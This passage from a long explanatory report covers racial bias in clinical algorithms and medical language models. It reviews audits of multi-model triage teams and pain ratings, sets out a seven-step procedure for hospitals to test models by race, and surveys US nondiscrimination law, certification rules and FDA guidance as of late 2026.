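Each team consisted of five copies of one model, which was Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 or Llama 3.3. The copies first rated the patient's urgency separately, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then read other copies' ratings and revised their own, twice, before a final step combined the five ratings into one. The researchers tried four arrangements, from one where every copy read all the others to a chain where each read only the one before it. They ran each model three times in each arrangement, for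 a total of 60 runs.

In 57 of the 60 runs, the Black versions of the cases got more urgent ratings on average than the White versions. In the other three, there was no difference. The average gap was 0.044 levels, equivalent to rating one Black patient in 23 one level more urgent.

The 60 runs all used the same 120 cases and only five models, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. Still, random variation would push the ratings in both directions, but in Llama's teams, the final rating depended on race in 70 of 1,440 comparisons, and the Black version was rated more urgent in all 70.

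Wang and colleagues argue that a team like this can pass the usual checks, such as equal accuracy across races. Suppose the correct rating is 2 for one patient and 3 for another, and a model rates both 2 when they are described as Black and 3 when they are described as White. It makes one mistake for each race, so its accuracy is equal, even though it always treats the Black version as more urgent. The real models behaved somewhat like this. On the 60 cases with a known correct rating, their average error differed between races by no more than 0.034 levels.

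Reading individual answers doesn't reveal racial bias, because each rating looks reasonable on its own. When the researchers asked two of the models to explain their ratings, the Black and White versions of the case received different ratings in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 explanations for those ratings mentioned race.

But the members don't pass a counterfactual audit. Working alone, the models changed their rating in 6% to 11% of comparisons when the patient's race changed, and usually made the Black version more urgent. The difference between races was therefore there before any discussion. (The one hint of a new bias concerns sex. Qwen3 showed no gap in imaging when it worked alone, but one in favour of men appeared during discussion and disappeared from the final answer. It involved ten cases, which the researchers selected because the gap had moved.)

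In one case, discussion widens an existing racial difference in ratings. A 47-year-old man has a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of Qwen3 rate him 3 when he is described as White, but when he is described as Black, three rate him 2 and two rate him 3. After one round of discussion, the two copies that had rated both versions of the patient the same switch to the majority's rating of 2 for the Black patient. This increases the average gap from 0.6 levels to a full level, and the team's final ratings are 3 for the White patient and 2 for the Black patient.

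Majority voting can also widen a racial gap, depending on how clear the case is. In a simplified example, five team members vote independently, and each rates a borderline patient as urgent 60% of the time if he is Black and 40% if he is White. The majority then rates him as urgent 68% of the time if he is Black and 32% if he is White, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to about 37. If the patient is clearly ill and each member's rates are 90% and 80%, the majority's rates are 99% and 94%, which narrows the gap from 10 points to about 5.

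Across all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the gap in Wang's data averaged 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. The paper emphasises that every model had at least one arrangement that amplified its bias, but some of these changes are tiny. When all of Qwen3's copies could read each other, its gap grew from 0.044 to 0.047, which amounts to one decision in 360. The data are much stronger evidence that discussion doesn't remove the bias than that it makes the bias worse.

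Instructing the final step to ignore race, or removing race from its input, barely changed the gap (by at most about 0.02 levels) because the members' ratings already contained the difference. Warning every member about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each member a different version of the patient. When all five members read each other's answers, the gap between the member who saw a Black patient and the one who saw a White patient shrank by between 67% and 94%. But leaving race out of every member's text removes the gap completely, and doing so was about as accurate. The researchers say their method would still be useful when other details reveal the patient's race, but they didn't test this.

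### Dialect and writing style

Audits can signal a patient's race with a label or a name, but patients also reveal it by how they speak and write. Outside medicine, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models make racist decisions about people based on their dialect alone. Young and Matthews cite that work and list dialect among the cues they didn't test. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. The reassuring results for names in the pain audit therefore may not hold for a patient who describes the same pain in African American English.

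Changing the race label in an invented case also leaves the rest of the text the same. If Black patients tend to describe an illness differently, as seemed to happen with depression on Facebook, a model could miss the illness in real patients and still give identical answers to both versions of the case. The clinician's writing style matters too, as Huang and colleagues found with stigmatising notes.

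### Why the results differ

| Audit | Decision | Result for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues (2024) | Whether a case is urgent | Urgent slightly more often, by fewer than 2 in 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | Urgency, from 1 to 5 | More urgent, by 0.044 levels on average |
| Young and Matthews | Pain, from 0 to 10 | Higher, by a median of 0.03 points when race was stated |
| Xing and Gouliev | Order of likely diagnoses | No clear pattern |
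| Bouguettaya and colleagues | Psychiatric treatment plan | Often worse, in the raters' judgement |

Some of the disagreement is about whether a very small difference counts as bias. Wang and colleagues report a bias and Young and Matthews report none, but in both studies the models' ratings leaned very slightly towards more care for Black patients. The gap was about 1% of the rating range for urgency in Wang and colleagues' study, and about 0.3% for pain in Young and Matthews'. Young and Matthews treated any difference of less than a tenth of the pain scale as equivalent to zero, and by that standard the urgency gap would count as zero too. That standard may be too lenient for triage, since a patient who moves by one level can wait much longer.

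The choice of model doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because the same model can show a one-sided difference on one task and almost none on another. Both audits tested Llama 3.3 70B. In its teams' final decisions, it never rated a White patient as more urgent than an otherwise identical Black patient. In the pain audit, it offered everyone an opioid and rated Black and White men's pain within 0.03 points of each other when the case stated race.

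Whether an audit finds large differences seems to depend most on the outcome it measures. The best evidence is the test of OpenEvidence, which used the same model, cases and labels for every question and found large differences only on the mental health question. Like that question, psychiatric treatment plans leave more to judgement than ordinary emergency decisions do.

The details given in a case probably affect the results too. In a trial run of the pain audit, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. A model that copies the score can't show bias in judging pain, but it would repeat the error if a nurse had recorded too low a score for a Black patient.

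Two audits compared stating a patient's race with implying it. Within each audit, the two approaches gave similar results, although one audit found worse treatment and the other found no disadvantage. The characteristic being labelled makes a bigger difference. Jarrett and colleagues (2026), whose work Young and Matthews summarise, found that a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led models to change triage priorities in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

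*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes a study by Ito and colleagues in which GPT-4's diagnoses were equally accurate across racial groups, and one by Hanna and colleagues that found no racial difference in the tone of generated medical text. But it also reports that Zack's team found GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented racial groups.

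Some large effects may be mostly noise. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, adding demographic details to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of six models' answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that models changed their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when given exactly the same prompt twice.

### More care, less care or more coercion

A difference in favour of Black patients can still cause harm. Emergency departments treat people in order of urgency, so moving one patient up makes someone else wait. In Wang's study, the models underrated urgency more often than they overrated it, and four of the five made slightly smaller errors when the patient was described as Black. If a hospital used these models, underestimated urgency would be more likely to harm White patients.

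The evidence that models recommend less care comes mainly from the psychiatric treatment plans and from the reduced testing that GPT-5 recommended for several marginalised groups. Neither result shows how much care Black patients would lose in a real hospital.

Extra mental health assessments are harder to classify as helpful or harmful. An assessment may help someone with undetected depression. For a homeless man who came in with a broken wrist, it could mean a longer wait, a psychiatric entry in his record and possibly an unwanted stay on a locked ward. The audits' main results don't cover restraint or involuntary admission, so they can't show how often a model's suggestion would lead to either.

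### Which models the audits cover

Several of the audited models are still in use. Young and Matthews tested GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in early November 2026, when providers were serving all four. The models in Wang's teams have open weights, so a hospital can download them and keep using them for as long as it likes.

These audits don't include GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026. The commercial models in the pain audit are mostly small, cheap versions from earlier generations, and the most capable OpenAI model in any of the emergency audits is GPT-5. Results for older models are a poor guide to newer ones, because the change in bias over time depends on the task. Racial differences in pain treatment seem to have shrunk since GPT-3, but stereotypes in invented cases were stronger in the reasoning models than in GPT-4.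 GPT-5 was no fairer than GPT-4o in the emergency department.

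## How to test a language model before it is used on patients

Published audits are a poor substitute for a hospital's own test. They often cover models older than the one on sale, and none uses the hospital's patients, prompts and software together. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, show how much the setting can matter. They used patients from a Chicago health system to test four models that detect cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein stiffens the heart muscle. One model had an AUC of 0.80 when its developers tested it on outside data, but only 0.49 in Chicago, which is no better than guessing.

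Seven steps would catch most of the failures that researchers have found. As a running example, suppose an emergency department wants a language model to read the nurse's note on each arriving patient and flag the patients a doctor should see at once.

### 1. Write down the decision and the harm from each error

The hospital should first write down who acts when the model flags a case, what they do, how urgent a case must be to be flagged, and who is harmed when the model is wrong. If staff wait until they have seen the results, they can pick whichever measure makes the model look fair.

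*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for hospitals and insurers, explains that the right measure depends on the decision. In emergency triage, a doctor can quickly check a patient, so the guide focuses on the critical cases that a system misses. In a care management programme, giving a place to someone who doesn't need it takes it from someone who does, so the guide focuses on whether patients with the same score have the same needs. On a psychiatric ward, where a flag can lead to restraint, false alarms cause most of the harm.

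The department should also decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one critical patient. If it would accept nine, each false alarm offsets one-ninth of the benefit of finding one such patient.

### 2. Check the reference answer

The cost-based score failed because its label was wrong, and a language model can fail the same way if the hospital tests it against the wrong answers. Nearly every US emergency department sorts patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance, so a developer who tests the model against past index levels would reward it for reproducing those differences.

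At one academic medical centre, Obermeyer and colleagues asked emergency physicians and nurses which conditions they would never want to miss, then identified the diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records that would reveal them. By that standard, the existing triage system caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

A language model's written advice can't be checked against a recorded outcome, so people have to rate it, and they miss a lot. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues presented EquityMedQA, a set of 4,619 medical questions meant to provoke biased answers. They had physicians, health equity experts and members of the public rate answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. The equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and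 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. A hospital that tests a model only on ordinary questions will therefore probably underestimate its bias.

The choice of raters also affects the rate of reported bias. On one mixed set of questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. Members of the public reported it more often than either group.

Pfohl and colleagues also tested Med-PaLM 2 on the nine questions that Omiye's team had used to show that chatbots can repeat race-based medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts noticed. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended kidney function calculators that include race. A majority vote would have passed all of these answers. A hospital would do better to give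 raters a list of known errors and to investigate any answer that even one rater flags.

### 3. Report sensitivity and calibration by group, with intervals

Developers often do not compare a model's performance across racial groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* reports that no external validation study of the four hospital readmission models it covers compared performance for Black and White patients. Studies that do compare groups seldom report how uncertain their results are. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 fairness measures and found that confidence intervals were rare and sample size was largely unaddressed.

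The suicide models showed why this matters, since their results for Black patients rested on about 30 visits. To estimate a sensitivity p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly this many patients with the outcome:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 70% with a margin of error of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 patients with the outcome in each group. If 5% of arrivals are critically ill, the department needs about 6,460 patients from each group. If 9% of its patients are Black, it needs about 72,000 arrivals to include that many Black patients.

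Even then, the margin of error for the difference between two such groups is about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points requires twice as many patients.

The amyloidosis audit is a good example of reporting by group, although it falls well short of these numbers. It had 59 Black and 103 White patients with the disease. Hourmozdi and colleagues dropped the model that had failed and gave these results for the other three:

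| Model | Sensitivity, Black patients | Sensitivity, White patients | Specificity, Black patients | Specificity, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo score | 68% | 64% | 86% | 86% |
| EchoNet-LVH | 54% | 56% | 96% | 99% |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis | 88% | 83% | 82% | 92% |

They gave most weight to missed cases because doctors already miss this disease more often in Black patients, which is the kind of reasoning step 1 calls for. The racial gaps on that measure are small. But with only 59 cases, EchoGo's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 6 points lower to 16 points higher for Black patients than for White patients. For EchoNet-LVH, the range is 18 points lower to 14 points higher. These ranges are too wide to support the team's conclusion that there is a "low risk of harms due to racial bias." Three team members also work for the company that makes EchoGo.

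Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024) had less trouble with scarce data in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*. They built four models to predict readmission after surgery, using records of 112,077 patients, about 10,300 of them Black. They kept the 18% of patients with no recorded race as a separate group, and more auditors should do this instead of dropping such patients.

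*Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the models passed the four-fifths rule for Black patients compared with White patients, and that only the small "other" category failed. The rule flags a model if one group's rate of favourable predictions is less than about 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the other's.

Checking that a model flags similar shares of Black and White patients is a weak test, because a model could pass while flagging White patients accurately and Black patients at random. In the same audit, AUCs and error rates differed significantly between racial groups in every model, and in some models Black patients had more false alarms than White patients. Ahmed adds that the audit didn't measure calibration.

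Testers can check a language model's calibration even if it gives urgency levels instead of percentages. Suppose it rates 400 Black patients and 400 White patients as level 3, and 100 of the Black patients and 60 of the White patients turn out to be critically ill. The shares are 25% and 15%, each with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so Black patients are at higher risk than White patients with the same rating.

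### 4. Change only the patient's race

Counterfactual audits can mislead if they have no White version of each case, as in the psychiatric treatment audit, or if a single name skews the results, as in the pain audit.

The department could take 1,000 real notes, remove identifying details and prepare several versions of each. One set would describe the patient as Black, as White or without mentioning race. Another would vary the patient's name, using many names for each group. A third would change the wording of the patient's quotes. Speakers of African American English would write one version, and clinicians would check that the symptoms stayed the same.

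Suppose the model gives the same answer to the Black and White versions of 960 notes. Of the other 40, it flags only the Black version in 30 and only the White version in 10. McNemar's test uses just the pairs that changed:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time. The model therefore seems to treat the two versions differently. The difference is 20 extra flags per 1,000 patients, or 2 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points.

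The number of changed answers means little on its own, because a language model's word choice is partly random, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out. The department should run the same version twice to see how often the answer changes anyway. If 40 answers change with nothing altered, about 20 should change in each direction, which would put McNemar's statistic close to zero.

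The pairs also need to come from different cases. If the department made its 1,000 pairs from 50 notes and 20 pairs of names, one unusual note could account for 20 of the 30 changes in one direction. Without that note, there would be 10 changes in each direction.

Testing several cues, groups and decisions also produces chance findings. A simple correction for 20 comparisons lowers the significance cutoff from 5% to 0.25%. The result above still meets that cutoff, but it wouldn't meet the 0.125% cutoff for 40 comparisons.

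### 5. Decide in advance when race should matter

A model should sometimes answer the two versions of a question differently. Pfohl and colleagues had raters compare paired answers and also asked them whether the ideal answers should differ. When raters thought the ideal answers should be the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. There was no clear relationship between differing answers and reported bias when raters thought the ideal answers should differ. An audit that counts every difference as bias will therefore count some correct answers as biased.

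In the amyloidosis study, about 20% of the Black patients and 4% of the White patients had the disease. (The researchers chose the comparison patients to make the overall figure about 5%, so these aren't population rates.) At those rates, EchoGo would produce the following results for every 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 40 |
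| Correctly flagged | 176 | 33 |
| Wrongly flagged | 144 | 77 |
| Total flagged | 320 | 110 |

The model flags Black patients almost three times as often, but if it flagged only 110 of every 1,000 Black patients, it would miss at least 90 of the 200 who have the disease.

Whether the flags do more good than harm is a separate matter, and it can be worked out for each group. Of the 63 measures that Matos and colleagues reviewed, only one, subgroup net benefit, was designed to capture this. If p is the share of the group with the disease and w is the weight of a false alarm relative to a found case, then:

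net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

If a false alarm counts as one-ninth of a found case, the tool's net benefit is the same as finding about 160 cases per 1,000 Black patients and 25 per 1,000 White patients, with no false alarms. If a false alarm counts as half a case, perhaps because the follow-up test is expensive or unpleasant, the figures are 104 and −5. The tool would still help Black patients but do White patients slightly more harm than good.

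Before testing a model, the emergency department should list the conditions for which race may change the model's answer, with the evidence for each. Otherwise, staff can find a medical excuse for almost any racial difference in the results. Race might reasonably move amyloidosis up the list of possible diagnoses for someone with heart failure, but it shouldn't change an estimate of kidney function or a dose of pain relief.

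A hospital that decides to take race into account may not need a separate model for each racial group. In their study of cancer recurrence, Khor and colleagues found that separate models were no fairer than one model with race as an input, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients.

### 6. Test the whole system

Hospitals rarely use a language model alone. One program may summarise the note, another may look up guidelines, and a clinician makes the final decision. Neither retrieval nor teams of models reliably removed bias in earlier audits, so testers should run the paired cases through the finished product, with the settings and documents that staff will use.

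The test should also count the patients who get no answer. Hourmozdi and colleagues found that two models that read heart ultrasounds gave no prediction for roughly 15% to 20% of patients. The main analysis excluded such patients, which left only 176 of 240 confirmed cases. EchoGo, one of the two models, caught 85% of those 176. If it had missed all the excluded cases, its sensitivity would have been about 62%. A language model can also refuse to answer or give an unusable reply, so the hospital should record how often this happens for each group.

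Clinicians may reduce a model's bias or add to it. Suppose the model underestimates the severity of illness in 6% of critically ill Black patients and 4% of critically ill White patients. If clinicians catch a quarter of the errors for Black patients and half of those for White patients, the final error rates are 4.5% and 2%, and the gap grows from 2 to 2.5 percentage points. At the hospital that used the cost-based score, doctors' choices did little to correct the ranking, so a human check may not fix the problem.

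The department can give clinicians the same cases with and without the model's rating, then compare their final decisions by patient race. After that, it could run the model on arriving patients for a few weeks without showing anyone the results. Hourmozdi and colleagues think that judging the value of such tools will ultimately require randomised trials in diverse populations.

### 7. Keep checking after launch

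A model that is fair at launch may not stay fair, because patients and treatments change. *Emerging algorithmic bias* calls this "fairness drift" and examines it in 1.7 million surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals, using 2013 for training and the following ten years for testing. Over that time, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% and women's share of cases rose from 7.6% to 11.5%. Readmission was also more common among Black patients than White patients, particularly between 2016 and 2020. A model fitted to the patients of 2013 could easily become less accurate for one group than another. Matos and colleagues warn that performance may decline first for the groups who benefited least initially.

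A vendor can replace a language model with a new version overnight. The department should therefore repeat the paired test on the same cases whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes.

Checks against real outcomes take longer. If the department sees 20 critically ill Black patients a month, it will need about 16 months to reach 323. After three months it will have 60, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so it could detect only a large gap. The department should decide before launch how large a gap would make it pause the tool.

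A model's errors are easy to miscount. A patient who is flagged, treated early and recovers may look like a false alarm, so reviewers should judge how ill patients were on arrival. Staff will hear little about patients the model wrongly failed to flag unless someone reviews a sample of unflagged patients.

Someone has to be responsible for this testing. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend a senior "steward" who keeps a list of every algorithm in the organisation and arranges repeated audits. They advise hospitals to suspend any biased tool they can't fix.

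### What the published tools leave out

None of the published tools covers all seven steps. The playbook defines an algorithm as "any quantitative information" that helps someone make a decision. That includes an urgency rating but not a paragraph of advice.

EquityMedQA covers written advice, but Pfohl and colleagues tested it on only two Google models, with one fixed prompt and one answer per question. They say their method can't show how a hospital's use of the model would affect patients' health.

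Two checklists cover what researchers should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is for prediction models. It says researchers should describe known health inequalities, state whether they assessed the outcome the same way for every group, and report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the checklist for language models. It adds the model's version, prompts and settings, which another hospital would need to repeat a test.

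The adaptation also dropped a useful request for results by subgroup from the item on performance, so researchers could complete that item without giving any figures for Black patients. They would still have to discuss fairness when interpreting their results.

| Tool | Most useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bias playbook | Steps 1, 2 and 7 | Built for scores and ratings, not written advice |
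| EquityMedQA | Steps 2, 4 and 5 | Doesn't measure effects on patients |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting step 3 | Sets no standard that a model must meet |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting step 4 | Doesn't ask for performance by subgroup |

Researchers don't always follow the checklists. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* found that one of nine studies fully reported how it had addressed fairness and six didn't report this at all. Of the eight chatbot studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, one cited TRIPOD-LLM and none published its full prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that few of 23 studies of kidney medicine addressed fairness or bias, even though race-based kidney equations are a well-known problem.

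### Objections to this kind of testing

Counterfactual audits use vignettes rather than real patients, and changing the race label in a vignette can't reveal harm that comes from how staff write about Black patients. The procedure therefore also includes a check of real outcomes, which show whether the model serves one group worse for any reason.

Most hospitals will struggle to find 323 Black patients with the outcome. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* solved this by pooling 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida, but pooled data can hide a problem at one hospital. Some large databases are also becoming less useful for this purpose. Ahmed reports that the National Inpatient Sample, a major source of US hospital data, dropped race from its 2023 release.

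If a hospital has no race data, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames and addresses. This works better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals, and mistakes in the estimates will usually make a gap look smaller than it is. For example, if true sensitivity is 60% for Black patients and 80% for White patients, and a fifth of the ill patients in each estimated group belong to the other, the measured figures will be 64% and 76%.

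A small hospital may not need to measure a model's calibration precisely to decide whether to adopt it. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) describes a way to plan a study when it is uncertain how well the model will perform. In a case study of a COVID-19 model, judging net benefit took considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely. However, a hospital with only 40 cases in a group still can't tell whether the model is fair to that group, and it should say so.

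Scarce data affect a model's predictions as well as its audit. In a breast cancer example, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* calculates that a study of 920 women would give less certain risk estimates for premenopausal women, who made up 26% of the participants.

Finally, a model can pass every test and still lead to unequal care. Suppose a follow-up programme uses a model that catches 70% of the patients who will fall ill in each group. Nurses phone everyone it flags, but they reach 80% of the White patients and 60% of the Black patients. The programme then helps 56% of the White patients who will fall ill and 42% of the Black patients. Retraining the model wouldn't help if the problem is that nurses call during working hours, when some patients can't answer. A hospital would find the gap only if it recorded who spoke to a nurse as well as whom the model flagged.

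## Legal duties and their enforcement

US hospitals must not discriminate by race through the clinical tools they use, but no federal rule requires them to compare a tool's errors across racial groups. The only specific duty to look for racial bias applies to tools that use race as an input. In 2026, the federal government also gave up its main legal means of acting against tools that do harm without using race.

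### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, while disparate impact means applying the same practice to everyone when it harms one group more, without a good enough reason. A disparate impact case doesn't require proof of intent. Once someone shows that the practice causes unequal harm, the organisation has to justify it, and can still lose if another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm.

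The cost-based score closely fits the second definition. It disadvantaged Black patients without using race, and a different label would have served its legitimate purpose about as well.

Most of the other tools that researchers have criticised also work this way. A pulse oximeter shines the same light through every finger, and a no-show model applies the same formula to every patient. The race-adjusted equations are the main exception, because they give a different result when a patient is recorded as Black.

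A language model that rates a patient differently when only the word "Black" changes is harder to classify under discrimination law. The patient gets different treatment because of race, but the hospital never intended that and may not know about it.

### The rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rule under it in 2024. The official text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), includes a short section on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. It has three parts:

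- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It must make "reasonable efforts" to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The definition of a tool is broad. It includes paper flowcharts used for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* also lists equations, calculators and the software that insurers use to review claims. But the second and third duties are much narrower than the first.

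| Tool | Race as an input? | Closest legal category | Must a hospital identify it because of race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 kidney equation | Yes | Disparate treatment | Yes |
| Original VBAC calculator | Yes | Disparate treatment | Yes |
| Cost-based score | No | Disparate impact | No |
| Pulse oximeter | No | Disparate impact | No |

A hospital could therefore comply with the second and third parts without ever examining the best-documented case of racial bias in the field, the cost-based score. That score would be on the hospital's list, but only because it used age and sex. The general ban in the first part still applies to such a tool, but it doesn't require the hospital to look for racial bias.

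The rule doesn't define "reasonable efforts." When HHS issued it, the agency said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. In practice, a hospital would list its tools, ask vendors which ones use race, and then replace or adjust the ones that do, or warn staff about them. Switching to the 2021 kidney equation would be an easy change.

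This gives hospitals a reason to prefer race-free tools whether or not they work better for Black patients. In the colorectal cancer study, the race-blind model put fewer Black patients in the higher-risk half.

The duties apply to organisations that receive HHS money, such as hospitals, insurers and state Medicaid programmes. A software company that only sells them a tool has no duties under this rule. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own suicide risk model, also appears to be outside the rule, which covers only programmes that HHS funds or runs.

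### Is the rule still in force?

Hospitals had to comply with the second and third parts by May 1, 2025. As that date approached, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had changed its priorities, removed several online compliance resources and begun a large reorganisation.

The nondiscrimination rule has survived so far. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS told hospitals in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination. The section on decision support tools was still in the official code in mid-July. Another part of HHS cited the rule in October as a reason to drop a different safeguard.

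HHS doesn't appear to have announced any finding against a hospital over a racially biased algorithm, but it does apply Section 1557 in other race cases. In September 2026, it found that admissions at Duke's medical school violated both Section 1557 and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (HHS, 2026).

If HHS found that a hospital had discriminated, it could require more than a change of software. Under the eCFR text, it can also order remedies for people who would have been in a programme "had the discrimination not occurred". That wording fits patients whom a biased score kept out of a care programme, but someone would have to identify them.

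### The end of disparate impact enforcement

Title VI bans race discrimination in any programme that receives federal money. For decades, agencies' regulations under it also banned practices with a discriminatory effect. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That December, the Justice Department removed the ban on discriminatory effects from its own Title VI regulations (Federal Register, 2025).

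HHS did the same on July 23, 2026, effective immediately. It argued that the old provisions went beyond the statute and gave hospitals an incentive to practice "racial balancing" to avoid trouble. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

Patients can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals have no right to bring such claims. Only the agencies could enforce that part of the law. Now that they have stopped, people with disparate impact claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI", according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

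The July rule didn't amend Section 1557, but that section takes both its ban on race discrimination and its means of enforcement from Title VI. HHS therefore seems unlikely to pursue a hospital under Section 1557 for something it has just declared lawful under Title VI. A hospital that bought the cost-based score today, without knowing about the bias, would probably face little risk of action by federal civil rights regulators.

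The new position may also discourage hospitals from testing their tools. If a disparity counts only as evidence of intent, a hospital that measured a disparity and kept using the tool could look worse than one that never checked.

Repairs that use race may also be harder to defend. According to LeadingAge, one of the deleted provisions let organisations give race special consideration to reach groups they underserved. Organisations might once have relied on that provision to defend scheduling software that minimises the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest. The waiting-time credit for kidney patients seems safer because it reverses a calculation that had disadvantaged those patients because of their race.

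### Disclosure by software companies

Since January 2025, companies with federally certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a health care AI blog, describes these "model cards", which cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known limits, the data it learned from and how well it performed in testing. Companies also had to manage the tool's risks.

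Both requirements are about to end under HTI-5, a rule finalised on October 26, 2026 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs certification. The rule's main effective date is December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a GAO review for Congress. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but decided to remove 14. The final rule still includes the proposed cut to model cards.

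ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not doctors on shift.

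The commenters have the better argument on this point. Many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to identify race inputs, but they will now have to get that information from vendors without a federal requirement that vendors disclose it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. Runquist supplies sample clauses and an equity checklist to use before buying. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

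### FDA guidance on pulse oximeters

The FDA reviews pulse oximeters before companies can sell them, so it could in principle refuse devices that misread dark skin, but it has relied on recommendations instead. In 2013 it advised manufacturers to include people with dark skin in their tests. A study in *JAMA*, which Sleep Review summarises, searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance. A company may have tested a diverse group without saying so in the summary, and mentioning skin colour doesn't necessarily mean it tested enough people.

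The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes updated recommendations for testing. It is a draft marked "not for implementation", and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version wouldn't be binding. But as an incentive, the FDA intends to review new labels within 30 days if a company shows that an existing device performs comparably across skin tones.

### State regulators and kidney patients

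State officials have relied mostly on letters, such as the one New York's regulators sent UnitedHealth in 2019 about the cost-based tool. In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the heads of 30 hospitals to list the decision tools they used and describe what they had done about racial bias. Neither inquiry seems to have led to a penalty. But states can act where the federal government has withdrawn, because the Section 1557 rule leaves stronger state protections in place.

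In April 2023, Anthony Randall, a Black patient waiting for a kidney transplant, sued Cedars-Sinai Medical Center and the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that runs the national transplant list. He challenged an equation that explicitly used race, so his case depended less on disparate impact than most complaints about algorithms would. Patients who regained waiting time did so under the transplant network's own rules, which were already in force when Randall sued, not through a court judgment.

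### Insurers that refuse coverage

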